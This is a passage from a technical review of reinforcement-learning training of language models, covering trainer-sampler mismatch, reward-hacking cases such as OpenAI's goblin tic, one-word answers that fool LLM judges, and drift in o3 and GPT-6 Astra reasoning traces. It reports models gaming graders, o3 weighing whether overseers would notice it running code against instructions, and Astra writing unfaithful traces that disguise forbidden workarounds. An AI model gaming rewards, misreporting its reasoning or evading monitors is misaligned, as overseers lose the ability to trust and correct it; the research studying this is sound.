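| vLLM, recorded by the sampler | Fell to about 0.4 |

The matched sampler also remained stable with other random seeds, a Llama model and a different dataset, although all the experiments used mathematics problems. Since only the arithmetic differed, the comparison shows that numerical mismatch alone can ruin a run.

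Updates computed in the trainer may not have the intended effect in the sampler. In the first ten steps of one run, the probabilities of 17.3 percent of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. The usual KL monitor may not reveal this problem. When the trainer recalculated the old probabilities, the KL estimates K1 and K3 stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward fell, because they compared the trainer with itself rather than with the sampler.

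Mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A rounding error can change which subnetworks the model selects, and the results then diverge sharply. The standard correction multiplies each token's update by k, the trainer's probability p divided by the sampler's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that exact correction can backfire, because a few enormous values of k dominate the update. They write the ratio as

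k = p + (1 − p) × d

where d is the factor by which the two programs disagree about the token's odds. If d is 3, a token with p = 0.99 has a k of 1.02, while one with p = 0.1 has a k of 2.8. A fixed cap on k, the solution Yao and colleagues proposed in 2025, therefore falls mainly on unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues cap d instead, which treats equal disagreements equally. Their method had the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

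Other remedies reduce the numerical mismatch between trainer and sampler itself. Qi and colleagues (2025) switched from BF16 to FP16, which also uses 16 bits but rounds more finely. Another group made the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of subnetworks. With vLLM, capping k and discarding rollouts with too much accumulated mismatch brought the reward close to VeXact's.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) controlled mismatch without a numerical fix. It found that mismatch grows during training and that repeatedly halving the learning rate kept it at a safe level. So although rounding starts the mismatch, the size of the updates helps determine whether it grows to an unsafe level.

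### Which control addresses which failure

| Failure | KL penalty towards the starting model | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Steadied entropy, sometimes at a cost in accuracy | A higher upper clipping limit, or limits on high-covariance tokens |
| Entropy explosion under a bonus | Should help in theory, since stray tokens add heavily to the divergence | A smaller bonus, or one restricted to plausible tokens |
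| Collapse onto one strategy | Did not prevent it | Balancing the growth of strategies |
| Training-inference mismatch | Does not remove the cause | Matched arithmetic, capped corrections or a lower learning rate |

The last two failures are hard to tell apart from a reward curve because in both, reward can rise for hundreds of steps before the run breaks down. Rounding errors may have contributed to the collapses that Huang and colleagues attribute to lost strategies, since changing the objective does not remove the numerical mismatch between sampler and trainer. If so, their balancing term worked partly by limiting how far the policy moved. Repeating the experiment with a sampler that numerically matches the trainer would show whether rounding errors contributed.

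Mismatch is therefore worth checking first. A developer can measure it on any batch by comparing the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens, whereas testing entropy or strategy requires new training runs. But the check may not explain strange wording in a healthy run. Most of these ablations tracked accuracy and entropy, and a model that settles on an odd phrase or the wrong language can still have low entropy, a high reward and no numerical mismatch.

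## Case reports: what graders rewarded or overlooked

A run with steady entropy and no numerical mismatch can still teach a model strange habits, because the grader may ignore some features of the text and reward others without the developer knowing. For example, a program that grades code only by running tests gives the same reward whether the comments are clear, missing or in another language.

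At the optimum under a KL penalty, a feature that doesn't affect the score keeps its original odds, while even a small advantage in score can multiply a feature's odds. During training, a feature that doesn't affect the score can still spread by chance or because it occurs alongside one that raises the score, but a feature that raises the score is reinforced throughout.

### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-documented case of an unnoticed preference, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The company's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, explains why this happened.

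After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked for the check to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

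GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time the company looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned the word about 78 times as often as a non-Nerdy response.

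The instructions explain part of that gap. But mentions had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that its training also contributed. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

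A slight preference may be enough to produce such a habit. If the answers in a group are otherwise equally good, GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, which turns even a tiny bonus for goblins into a full-sized advantage.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the creatures also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions of them in both conditions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other outputs.

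Supervised fine-tuning then gave the habit a second way to spread. Developers often reuse a model's own outputs as examples for later training, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Such reuse could matter a good deal, because reinforcement learning amplifies rare habits slowly at first, and imitation can carry a habit past that early stage.

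OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

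### What the audit establishes

The audit compared outputs for the same task, so the result can't be explained by some subjects calling for goblins and also happening to score well. The 76.2 percent is also unlikely to be luck. It requires at least 21 datasets, 16 of them positive, and 21 coin tosses produce 16 or more heads only about one time in 75. A coincidence is somewhat more likely than that because the audit picked this reward out from among others. The figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the preference was.

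Answers containing "goblin" may have scored higher because they were playful, not because of the word itself. The reward was supposed to favour playful answers, and those probably contain more goblins. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures, but its comparison is consistent with either explanation. Editing the word out of the answers and scoring them again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

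The evidence for transfer is that two quantities rose together. Transfer is plausible because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, and Reflection AI's model similarly carried its follow-up questions into ordinary conversation. But a second reward that encouraged whimsy everywhere, or a new batch of fine-tuning data, would also have raised both quantities.

The fixes don't test whether the reward caused the habit either. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell when the Nerdy personality was removed, but we would expect that from removing a prompt that accounted for two thirds of them, whatever the reward had done in training. The rise in GPT-5.5 shows only that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. A proper test would train two copies of one checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, but OpenAI describes no such run. The reward is still the most likely origin because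 it favoured outputs with creatures over others for the same task, and the words were concentrated where it applied.

### Gibberish with a near-perfect score

A stray "goblin" leaves a sentence readable, but a flaw in the grader can ruin the whole text if little else keeps the policy near ordinary language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue excerpts from books. The grader was a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and the reward was the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive.

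Without a KL penalty, the model answered each of the published excerpts with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such text 99.97 percent positive on average. Adding an entropy bonus produced more varied nonsense with the same average score. The classifier had been trained on real reviews, but it rewarded these strings even though they were unlike any review.

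Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured the damage on six tasks. They trained GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, to write 40-token texts. The reward was 1 if a text met a condition, such as containing a given word or passing a sentiment classifier, and 0 otherwise. With reward alone, the model met every condition 100 percent of the time. The table gives word variety, which is roughly the share of words in a text that are not repeats:

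| Condition for the reward | Before training | Reward alone | Reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Contains "WikiLeaks" | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Contains a science word | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Contains a politics word | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

A variety of 0.27 means a 40-word text has about 11 different words. With the penalty, the model still satisfied the positive-sentiment classifier 98 percent of the time and repeated itself no more than before.

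In the word tasks, one "amazing" was enough for the full reward, yet the samples contain runs like "so amazing and amazing they so amazing". This probably happens because a policy can make a word very likely to appear by raising its probability at every position. If "amazing" has a 10 percent chance at each of 40 positions, it appears at least once in 98.5 percent of texts, and four times on average. The grader gave no extra reward for repetition but didn't penalize it either, so this is a blind spot of the first kind.

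Negative sentiment is the exception in the table, and the paper does not explain why. Variety within each text hardly fell, but the texts became more like one another. Their similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.82 to 0.93 without the KL penalty and still reached 0.92 with it. For positive sentiment, similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.95 without the penalty and to 0.91 with it. This fits the earlier calculation that a KL penalty restrains gibberish better than it restrains fixed templates.

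In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues list reports of similar degeneration in translation, summarization, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation. But training without a KL penalty does not always cause degeneration. RLHF Book shows a GRPO run of about a million episodes on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with no KL penalty. The reward climbed, the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, and the run looked healthy. The reward was verifiable, and a string of repeated words would rarely pass such a check.

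### One-word answers that pass

Answers to open-ended questions are hard to check with a program, so some developers have a language model judge whether the policy's response is right, given the question and the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. In one run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently marked as correct.

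On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this judge accepts the bare word "Solution" 90.5 percent of the time. A policy that solves 60 percent of the problems would raise its reward by about half if it answered only "Solution" instead. Once the judge accepts every response in a group, the rewards are all equal, so GRPO gets no signal to move the policy back toward solving the problems.

A weak KL penalty would not have stopped this behavior. If the reference model writes only "Solution" one time in a million, a policy that always does so has a KL divergence of 13.8 from it, using natural logarithms. With *DeepSeek-R1*'s coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.014, while the gain in reward is 0.3. The coefficient would have to exceed about 0.02 before honest work scored higher.

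Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses, including a colon and a blank space, on questions from five benchmarks. None of the ten answers anything, so every acceptance is an error:

| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
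| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Among Qwen2.5 models used as judges, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good judgement with few false acceptances. False acceptances rose again at 32 and 72 billion parameters, so a larger judge was not necessarily safer.

The last row shows the paper's own defence. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. The row above shows that most of the improvement over the plain 7-billion-parameter model came from the ordinary examples, but adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors.

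Other defences gave mixed results. Letting the judge reason first and take a majority vote over five attempts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-acceptance rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but raised the smaller model's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the large judge's rate from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K mathematics problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning questions. Judges also often need to see the question to grade general reasoning answers.

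A fixed list of ten strings is also a weaker test of a judge than a policy in training, which can find new strings by chance. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched for strings to which open-weight judges assign high probability, and found sets that raised the false acceptance rate above 90 percent in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

### A reversed reward and fluent text

So far the text itself gave the problem away. Ziegler and colleagues also describe a failure in which the text stayed fluent. They were training a model on human judgements of which continuation was most positive, with the objective

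r(y) − β log[π(y) / ρ(y)]

where r is the reward model's score and ρ the original language model. While the researchers were asleep, a bug in rewritten code reversed the sign of the reward.

On its own, reversing the whole expression gives −r(y) + β log[π(y) / ρ(y)], which pays the policy for moving away from natural language. The output would have been gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and for that term the two reversals cancel, leaving

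−r(y) − β log[π(y) / ρ(y)]

The optimum is then proportional to ρ(y) e^(−r(y)/β). A meaningless string has a tiny probability under ρ, so it stays rare. Among fluent texts, those with the lowest scores gain the most.

The instructions told human raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. But the model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening was innocent, and the researchers noticed only after training had finished. They suggest giving raters a way to halt a run, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

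The grader had no blind spot here, since it scored the explicit text low, as intended. The case is useful because it separates the two terms of the objective:

| Reward | KL penalty | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Normal | Fluent and cheerful |
| Positive sentiment | None | The same gibberish for different prompts |
| Reversed | Still favours natural language | Fluent and explicit |

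The middle row comes from the experiment with the Amazon classifier, so the table is not a controlled comparison. It still gives a reason not to treat fluency as evidence that a reward is sound.

Human graders can also miss problems. In the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The model learned to copy, taking 98 percent of the sentences in its news summaries and 71 percent of those in its Reddit summaries word for word from the source text. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 84 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for Reddit.

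The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copying reliably produces accurate summaries: 29 of 30 copied news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the untrained model. But the raters also preferred the first three sentences of an article to a human summary, and the researchers suspect that some raters checked for copying because it was quick. If so, the reward model learned to favor copying partly from this shortcut.

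### The right box and the wrong object

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, September 2026) studies models that look at a photograph and find an object to suit a stated need. For "I need to sit down", the model should reason its way to the chair and draw a box around it. The reward depended on the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, plus a small check on formatting, so a box in the right place earned full marks even if the model had named a different object. In one example, the model drew a box around a pair of scissors and called it a knife.

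They first fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on a larger model's reasoning, then ran 500 steps of GRPO and tested it on 10,000 examples before and after:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| Correct box, wrong object named (share of all examples) | 4.01% | 4.98% |
| Wrong object named (share of correct boxes) | 6.54% | 7.94% |

The paper calls this "thinking drift", which is different from a change in how the model uses language. The researchers based this claim on whether the object name in the final answer matched the correct one, and did not assess the reasoning itself. The prompt did not ask for a name, but the model supplied one because its earlier fine-tuning examples had included one.

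Sun and colleagues stress that 85 of the 539 boxes that GRPO newly corrected, or 15.8 percent, had the wrong name, compared with 6.54 percent of the boxes that were correct before GRPO. The comparison is not quite fair, because objects that the model had previously failed to box correctly are presumably also harder to name.

The other counts are more convincing. The mismatch between box and name appeared only after GRPO in 229 examples and only before it in 132. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in which test examples were chosen (p = 3.7 × 10⁻⁷). Subtracting the 85 newly corrected boxes from the 229 leaves 144 examples in which the box was correct both times but the name went from right to wrong, which difficulty can't explain.

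The effect is small, though, and comes from one training run, and the statistical test does not account for variation between runs. In another of the paper's experiments, which used everyday requests, naming improved slightly. A model trained with the same kind of reward named the right object 82.2 percent of the time after 100 steps and 83.7 percent after 500. Naming and locating an object draw on some of the same knowledge, so training one can improve the other, and a feature the reward ignores does not necessarily get worse.

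The proposed remedy gives the model credit when its reasoning makes the correct answer more probable. This credit, combined with a term that ties it to the accuracy of the box, raised the share of correctly named objects from 83.7 to 86.6 percent on everyday requests and from 71.5 to 75.0 percent on unusual ones. If the correct answer includes the object's name, as it did in the fine-tuning examples, part of this gain may come from rewarding the name.

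### Which cases become public

There are few case reports like these, and which ones exist depends partly on what people happen to notice. Zhao and colleagues found the flaw they reported because a run visibly collapsed. The word "goblin" is rare and funny enough for users to complain about. A reward that slightly favoured "however" could have worked in the same way without anyone investigating.

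Companies also choose what to publish. The goblins were harmless, and OpenAI could present a cause and a fix together. A company has less reason to describe a habit that it cannot explain or that embarrasses it. The published cases therefore cannot show how common such problems are.

The case reports also leave out words that the reward favoured but that never spread. Any reward will score outputs containing some words slightly higher than outputs without them, and with thousands of common words, many will look favoured. Most of them presumably never become tics. To estimate how dangerous a small preference is, researchers would need to know how many favoured words stayed rare, but the goblin report covers only words that spread.

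Controlled comparisons are rare in the cases where they would be most useful. Korbak and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty on the same tasks, but their model had 117 million parameters and wrote 40 tokens at a time. The goblin case involves models that hundreds of millions of people use, but it has no comparison run.

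## Observations of leading models' reasoning and prose

Companies choose which of their own findings to publish, but anyone can collect the prose that leading models show to users. Raw reasoning traces are harder to obtain because developers often show users only a summary, though some give outside evaluators temporary access. Eadicicco (2026), in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, reports that METR examined about 1,300 raw traces while investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, worries that a future investigator might find only numbers in such traces.

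### Odd words in o3's reasoning

Much of the evidence concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from OpenAI, includes excerpts from a late stage of o3's capability training, before any safety training. In one excerpt, the model considers whether anyone would notice if it ran code against instructions. It writes that using code "is parted of conversation" and that "They can inspect vantage of conversation". "Parted" seems to mean "part", and "vantage" perhaps means a view or a record, so a reader can follow the argument. In another excerpt, the words "makes illusions" appear in brackets after a mention of the conversation's final reward and have no obvious meaning.

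Researchers found some of this vocabulary by comparing word frequencies in the traces with those in ordinary web text and looking for extreme outliers. This works for words like "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in degenerate passages, but less well for ordinary words used with a new meaning. As training went on, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it from outside the scenario. The researchers discovered this only through extensive manual reading.

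They then tracked these three words and "reward" across successive checkpoints in five test scenarios. All four were rare early in capability training but became more common later, and a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the scenario. The rise in frequency is weak evidence of language drift, because o3 also came to reason more about graders and oversight, which would itself make such words more common. The change in what the words referred to is stronger evidence. But a person might also call a grader a scoreboard, so this drift looks more like slang than a private code.

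o3 also used the name "Redwood" loosely. Across the same scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, but o3 used the word for many things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR had noticed the same usage in GPT-5.

### Later OpenAI models

GPT-5's traces also contained stranger passages, such as "Ear illusions". In November 2025, METR examined 81 traces from GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and again found what it calls non-standard language. In a programming task, the model wrote that some solutions might be invalid because of "code illusions", which may mean code that only looks right. In a fictional emergency, it wrote "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops", which omits small words, as a person's notes might, but is still clear.

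METR saw limited evidence that such language was rarer than in GPT-5, but drew no confident conclusions because the sample was small. Of the 81 traces, 50 came from scenarios that tested for misconduct or sabotage, so the sample cannot show how often the model writes this way in everyday use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's evaluators could generally understand the raw reasoning, but it contained unclear phrases more often. They expect that some of these phrases, but not all, would make sense to someone who knew the context. The assessment covered only single-turn problems, but AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in later turns of longer tasks.

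OpenAI tested how informative the traces were by having a second model read only Astra's reasoning and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. For most trace lengths, the second model did worse with Astra's traces than with GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces that left out the relevant evidence, and some were empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

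In a few tests, Astra's traces were readable but still did not accurately reflect its behavior. When a health question included the patient's own opinion, that opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave reasons that appeared independent of it. In a coding test with impossible tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as normal code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. These traces would score well on fluency, but they are less useful to a developer than clumsy but complete ones.

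Astra may also need its written reasoning less. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier exposure to the problems may have inflated Astra's result. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra relies less on written reasoning to reach correct answers, so rewarding correct answers does less to shape that reasoning. The situation is similar for the Sokoban agents that played equally well without reasoning.

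### Faults in serving a model

The software that runs a model can garble its text even when the weights are sound. Many companies host open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, and each company chooses its own settings, including the number format and sampling temperature. A faulty setup can produce unlikely tokens, which may then lead to more of them, as happened in the code agents.

*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* showed that changing the host can make R1's reasoning far more readable. The author asked R1 100 graduate-level science questions several times each and used GPT-4o to score the traces for illegibility. The first test used two hosts, Novita and Azure. Many Azure responses had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, so the author repeated the test with Novita alone. In the repeat test, GPT-4o marked down the three worst traces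 for chemical notation, repetition and unclear phrasing, but none of the three was gibberish.

The host in the earlier test had returned a lot of gibberish. That host and Novita seem to have used the same 8-bit number format, so the format alone does not explain the difference. R1 also gave fewer wrong answers through Novita, especially on questions where the earlier host's reasoning had been unreadable. This counts against the idea that the gibberish was an efficient private language. However, this result shows only that unreadable reasoning did worse than readable reasoning, and unreadable reasoning could still be better than none.

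According to the note, a faulty setup can garble the final response as well as the reasoning, so an evaluator can check both. A third-party host is an unlikely cause of o3's vocabulary, because OpenAI ran the model itself and saw the words change from checkpoint to checkpoint. Developers' own systems can also have faults. While METR was evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and advised METR to repeat its tests.

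### Rival explanations of the odd text

Researchers disagree about why a capable model would write "makes illusions" in the middle of an argument. The odd text may be shorthand. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Eadicicco that models could use shorthand to work faster, as people do when they take notes. Jacob Andreas of MIT suggested that illegible reasoning might be the best way to meet a training goal such as taking fewer steps, but he added that researchers do not know which theory of chain-of-thought reasoning is correct.

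The best evidence for shorthand is the missing small words in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the compressed style of Astra. Shorthand explains the odd nouns less well, because a bracketed "makes illusions" adds tokens, as does repeating an odd word. Even text that looks compressed may not be efficient, since a model trained on human notes could imitate their style without gaining anything from it.

Another explanation is that credit assignment reinforced words like "illusions" only because they appeared in rewarded traces. This would account for words with no function, but the evidence for o3 is indirect. OpenAI's post does not compare the rewards of traces with and without these words.

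Sullivan and Koller explain more generally that language drifts because nothing in the reward favours plain English. The new uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" are the best evidence for this in a leading model, since they developed gradually during training for other goals. In practice, this explanation is hard to separate from the one based on leftover habits, because such habits are one way language can drift.

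Some researchers think that capability training shifted o3's vocabulary and that safety training later produced its worst text, the strings in which one odd word appears several times in a row. OpenAI's excerpts show that "illusions", "vantage" and "parted" were already present before safety training began, so safety training did not introduce these words, though it could have made them more repetitive. Safety training did change the traces in other ways. In one scenario, the share that mentioned oversight or grading fell from 54.9 percent at the late checkpoint to 2.7 percent in the released model.

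These explanations could all be true, because they address different features of the text. Pressure for brevity could remove small words, chance could make a useless noun common, and later training could make the model repeat that noun in a loop. Evidence that one model's terse grammar saves tokens would therefore do little to explain why another model writes "disclaim".

### Whether readable traces show that drift is avoidable

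*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* finds that R1's reasoning on hard science questions is usually long but fluent throughout, while o3's soon becomes hard to understand. Since R1 also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, o3's language may have been a side effect of OpenAI's particular methods. On this view, a model that starts from clear reasoning and trains without serious faults will mostly keep writing clearly.

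Other researchers reply that developers trained the readable models to be readable. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded R1 for consistent language and fine-tuned it on examples of readable reasoning. R1 therefore shows that countermeasures can work, but not what would have happened if DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers.

Training can also shape reasoning traces indirectly. A developer that never grades traces may still fine-tune a new model on an older model's readable traces. Training on clear final answers could also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that grading put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but even if that is right, these indirect influences remain possible.

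If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on o3's traces, GPT-5 might have learned to use "illusions" by imitation, and the two models would count as a single case of drift. The goblin report shows that OpenAI has reused model outputs in fine-tuning, but not whether it reused o3's reasoning.

Both sides can explain almost any trace. Those who expect reinforcement learning to make reasoning unreadable can suppose that the developer of a model that writes clearly shaped its reasoning in some undisclosed way, while those who disagree can blame nonsense on a poor training setup. R1 is good evidence that strong reasoning does not require language as odd as o3's. But R1-Zero mixed languages, which suggests that reasoning may not stay readable when training rewards only correct answers.

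### Prose written for users

The text that models show to users has become hard to read in its own way. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier psychological research had linked to slower or more difficult reading. They studied nine leading or nearly leading models (four from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, and the open-weight GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and five smaller open models.

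The models chatted with a simulated user, fixed bugs in real code repositories and wrote persuasive essays. To compare the models with people, the researchers matched the chats with film subtitles, the coding sessions with Stack Exchange posts and the essays with 2,934 highly rated school essays. Software analysed the grammar of each sentence, and a classifier checked two of the harder categories.

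| Construction | Example from a model | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | More in all nine |
| Rare word sequences | "verified red" | More in all nine |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | More in most, in chat |
| Long distance between grammatically linked words | A subject far from its verb | Longer in most, in chat |
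| Relative clause without "that" | "job you hate" | More in most, in chat |

The human comparisons are approximate. Film dialogue differs from a chat about savings accounts, and pupils in grades 6 to 12 may use a simpler vocabulary than an adult would. The result for rare word sequences depends entirely on the comparison with those pupils, because the subtitles and Stack Exchange posts defined which sequences were rare in the other two settings.

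Clark and colleagues therefore added a comparison that kept the meaning the same, using a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a construction became less common after the round trip, the model had used it where another wording was available. In leading models' writing, the constructions that became less common were rare word pairs, inanimate subjects with animate verbs, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and relative clauses without "that". The effects were generally smaller in the essays, where long dependencies did not become shorter.

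Translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so some of this loss would occur with any text, and the differences between models are more informative. The Llama models changed little. In the Olmo family, the effect was larger in the instruction-following model than in the model trained only on text prediction, and larger still in the model trained to reason. Although the reasoning model has only 7 billion parameters, it showed effects on rare word sequences as large as those of the leading models.

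Newer models are not always worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on difficult constructions in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the confidence intervals did not overlap in eight of them. The study measured features of the text, not how well people understood it. For example, a short relative clause such as "the job you hate" is common in speech and unlikely to trouble anyone on its own.

Overuse also occurs outside English. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a Mandarin construction that rejects one description in favour of another. Five models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. Annotators judged that the contrast served a purpose in 45.9 percent of the sampled model uses and 63.6 percent of the human ones, and was optional in most of the rest. If those shares hold generally, the models used the construction needlessly about 4 to 15 times as often as people, and usefully about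 2 to 7 times as often. The human sample had only 33 examples, so the difference in shares could be due to chance.

### A possible link to training goals

Clark and colleagues propose that training for mathematics, code and reasoning favours dense text because tokens are costly, and that this habit spreads to ordinary prose. They tested part of the idea by using GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct form, such as with or without the optional word "that". Some runs penalised length.

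Without a KL penalty, every run with a length penalty ended up almost always using the short form. In the two constructions with an optional "that", the runs used it over 98 percent of the time at every strength of the length penalty. Theory predicts this collapse onto the highest-scoring text. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the preference for the short form rose more gradually as the length penalty grew.

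In the runs with neither penalty, both forms earned the same reward, yet the share of short forms ended anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the random seed. A model can therefore develop a fixed grammatical habit without any pressure for brevity. Similarly, a model rewarded equally for printing 1 or 2 settled on one number.

The preference for short forms also spread to constructions outside the training data, with models dropping "that" after "sure" and "so". Transfer to less similar grammar was much weaker. Of four such constructions, only the choice between two possessive forms shifted, and only without a KL penalty.

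The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but not that one did so in Claude or GPT-5.6. Outsiders do not know whether or how the companies behind those models penalized length. The task also did not test the two features that all nine leading models overused, which are rare word sequences and inanimate subjects with animate verbs. The trend across the Olmo models fits the proposal, but each stage of their training changed the examples as well as the objective. Clark and colleagues describe their experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the best way to find the cause would be to study leading models during training.

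### Questions that need training checkpoints

Outside evaluators usually see one or two versions of a model for a short time. Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days, with visible reasoning on two of them, and could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for comparison. According to OpenAI, even the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from up to 80 percent of some long simulated cyberattacks in AISI's tests. With such limited access, evaluators cannot tell when an odd word first appeared or how the reward was changing at the time.

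Developers could narrow down the causes with saved checkpoints. If "illusions" first became common when training moved to a new set of tasks, they could examine those tasks and their grader. If the word was already common before reinforcement learning, the model probably copied it from earlier training text. Saved rollouts would also show whether attempts containing the word earned more reward than other attempts at the same task.

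A developer could test for a cause by copying one checkpoint and continuing to train the copies with and without a length penalty, a reward for plain language or safety data. Repeating the same run with different random seeds would help separate shorthand from chance. If brevity is useful, grammar should become shorter in similar ways across most runs. If odd nouns such as "illusions" spread by chance, they might differ from run to run. A noun that appeared in every run would need another explanation, such as a grader that scores it higher or a bias in the starting model.

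## Tests that detect drift and separate it from deliberate gaming

Saved checkpoints help only if someone notices that the text has changed. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with ordinary bugs, which make a test score collapse or a training metric spike. The goblins did neither, and users and employees noticed them by reading the model's output. After noticing a habit, someone still has to work out whether training accidentally reinforced it or the model adopts it because it expects the grader to approve.

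### What routine signals catch and miss

Training software can record most of these signals at little cost:

| Signal | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A breakdown that stops the policy from solving tasks | Any change that the grader ignores or favours |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Stray symbols and other text the starting model would rarely write | A language switch concentrated at one point |
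| Entropy | Near-certain choices, or a spread into random tokens | A change in which words the model prefers |
| Length | Reasoning that disappears or runs to the token limit | Nonsense of normal length |
| Repetition within a text | Loops of the same word or phrase | A stock phrase that appears once in every text |
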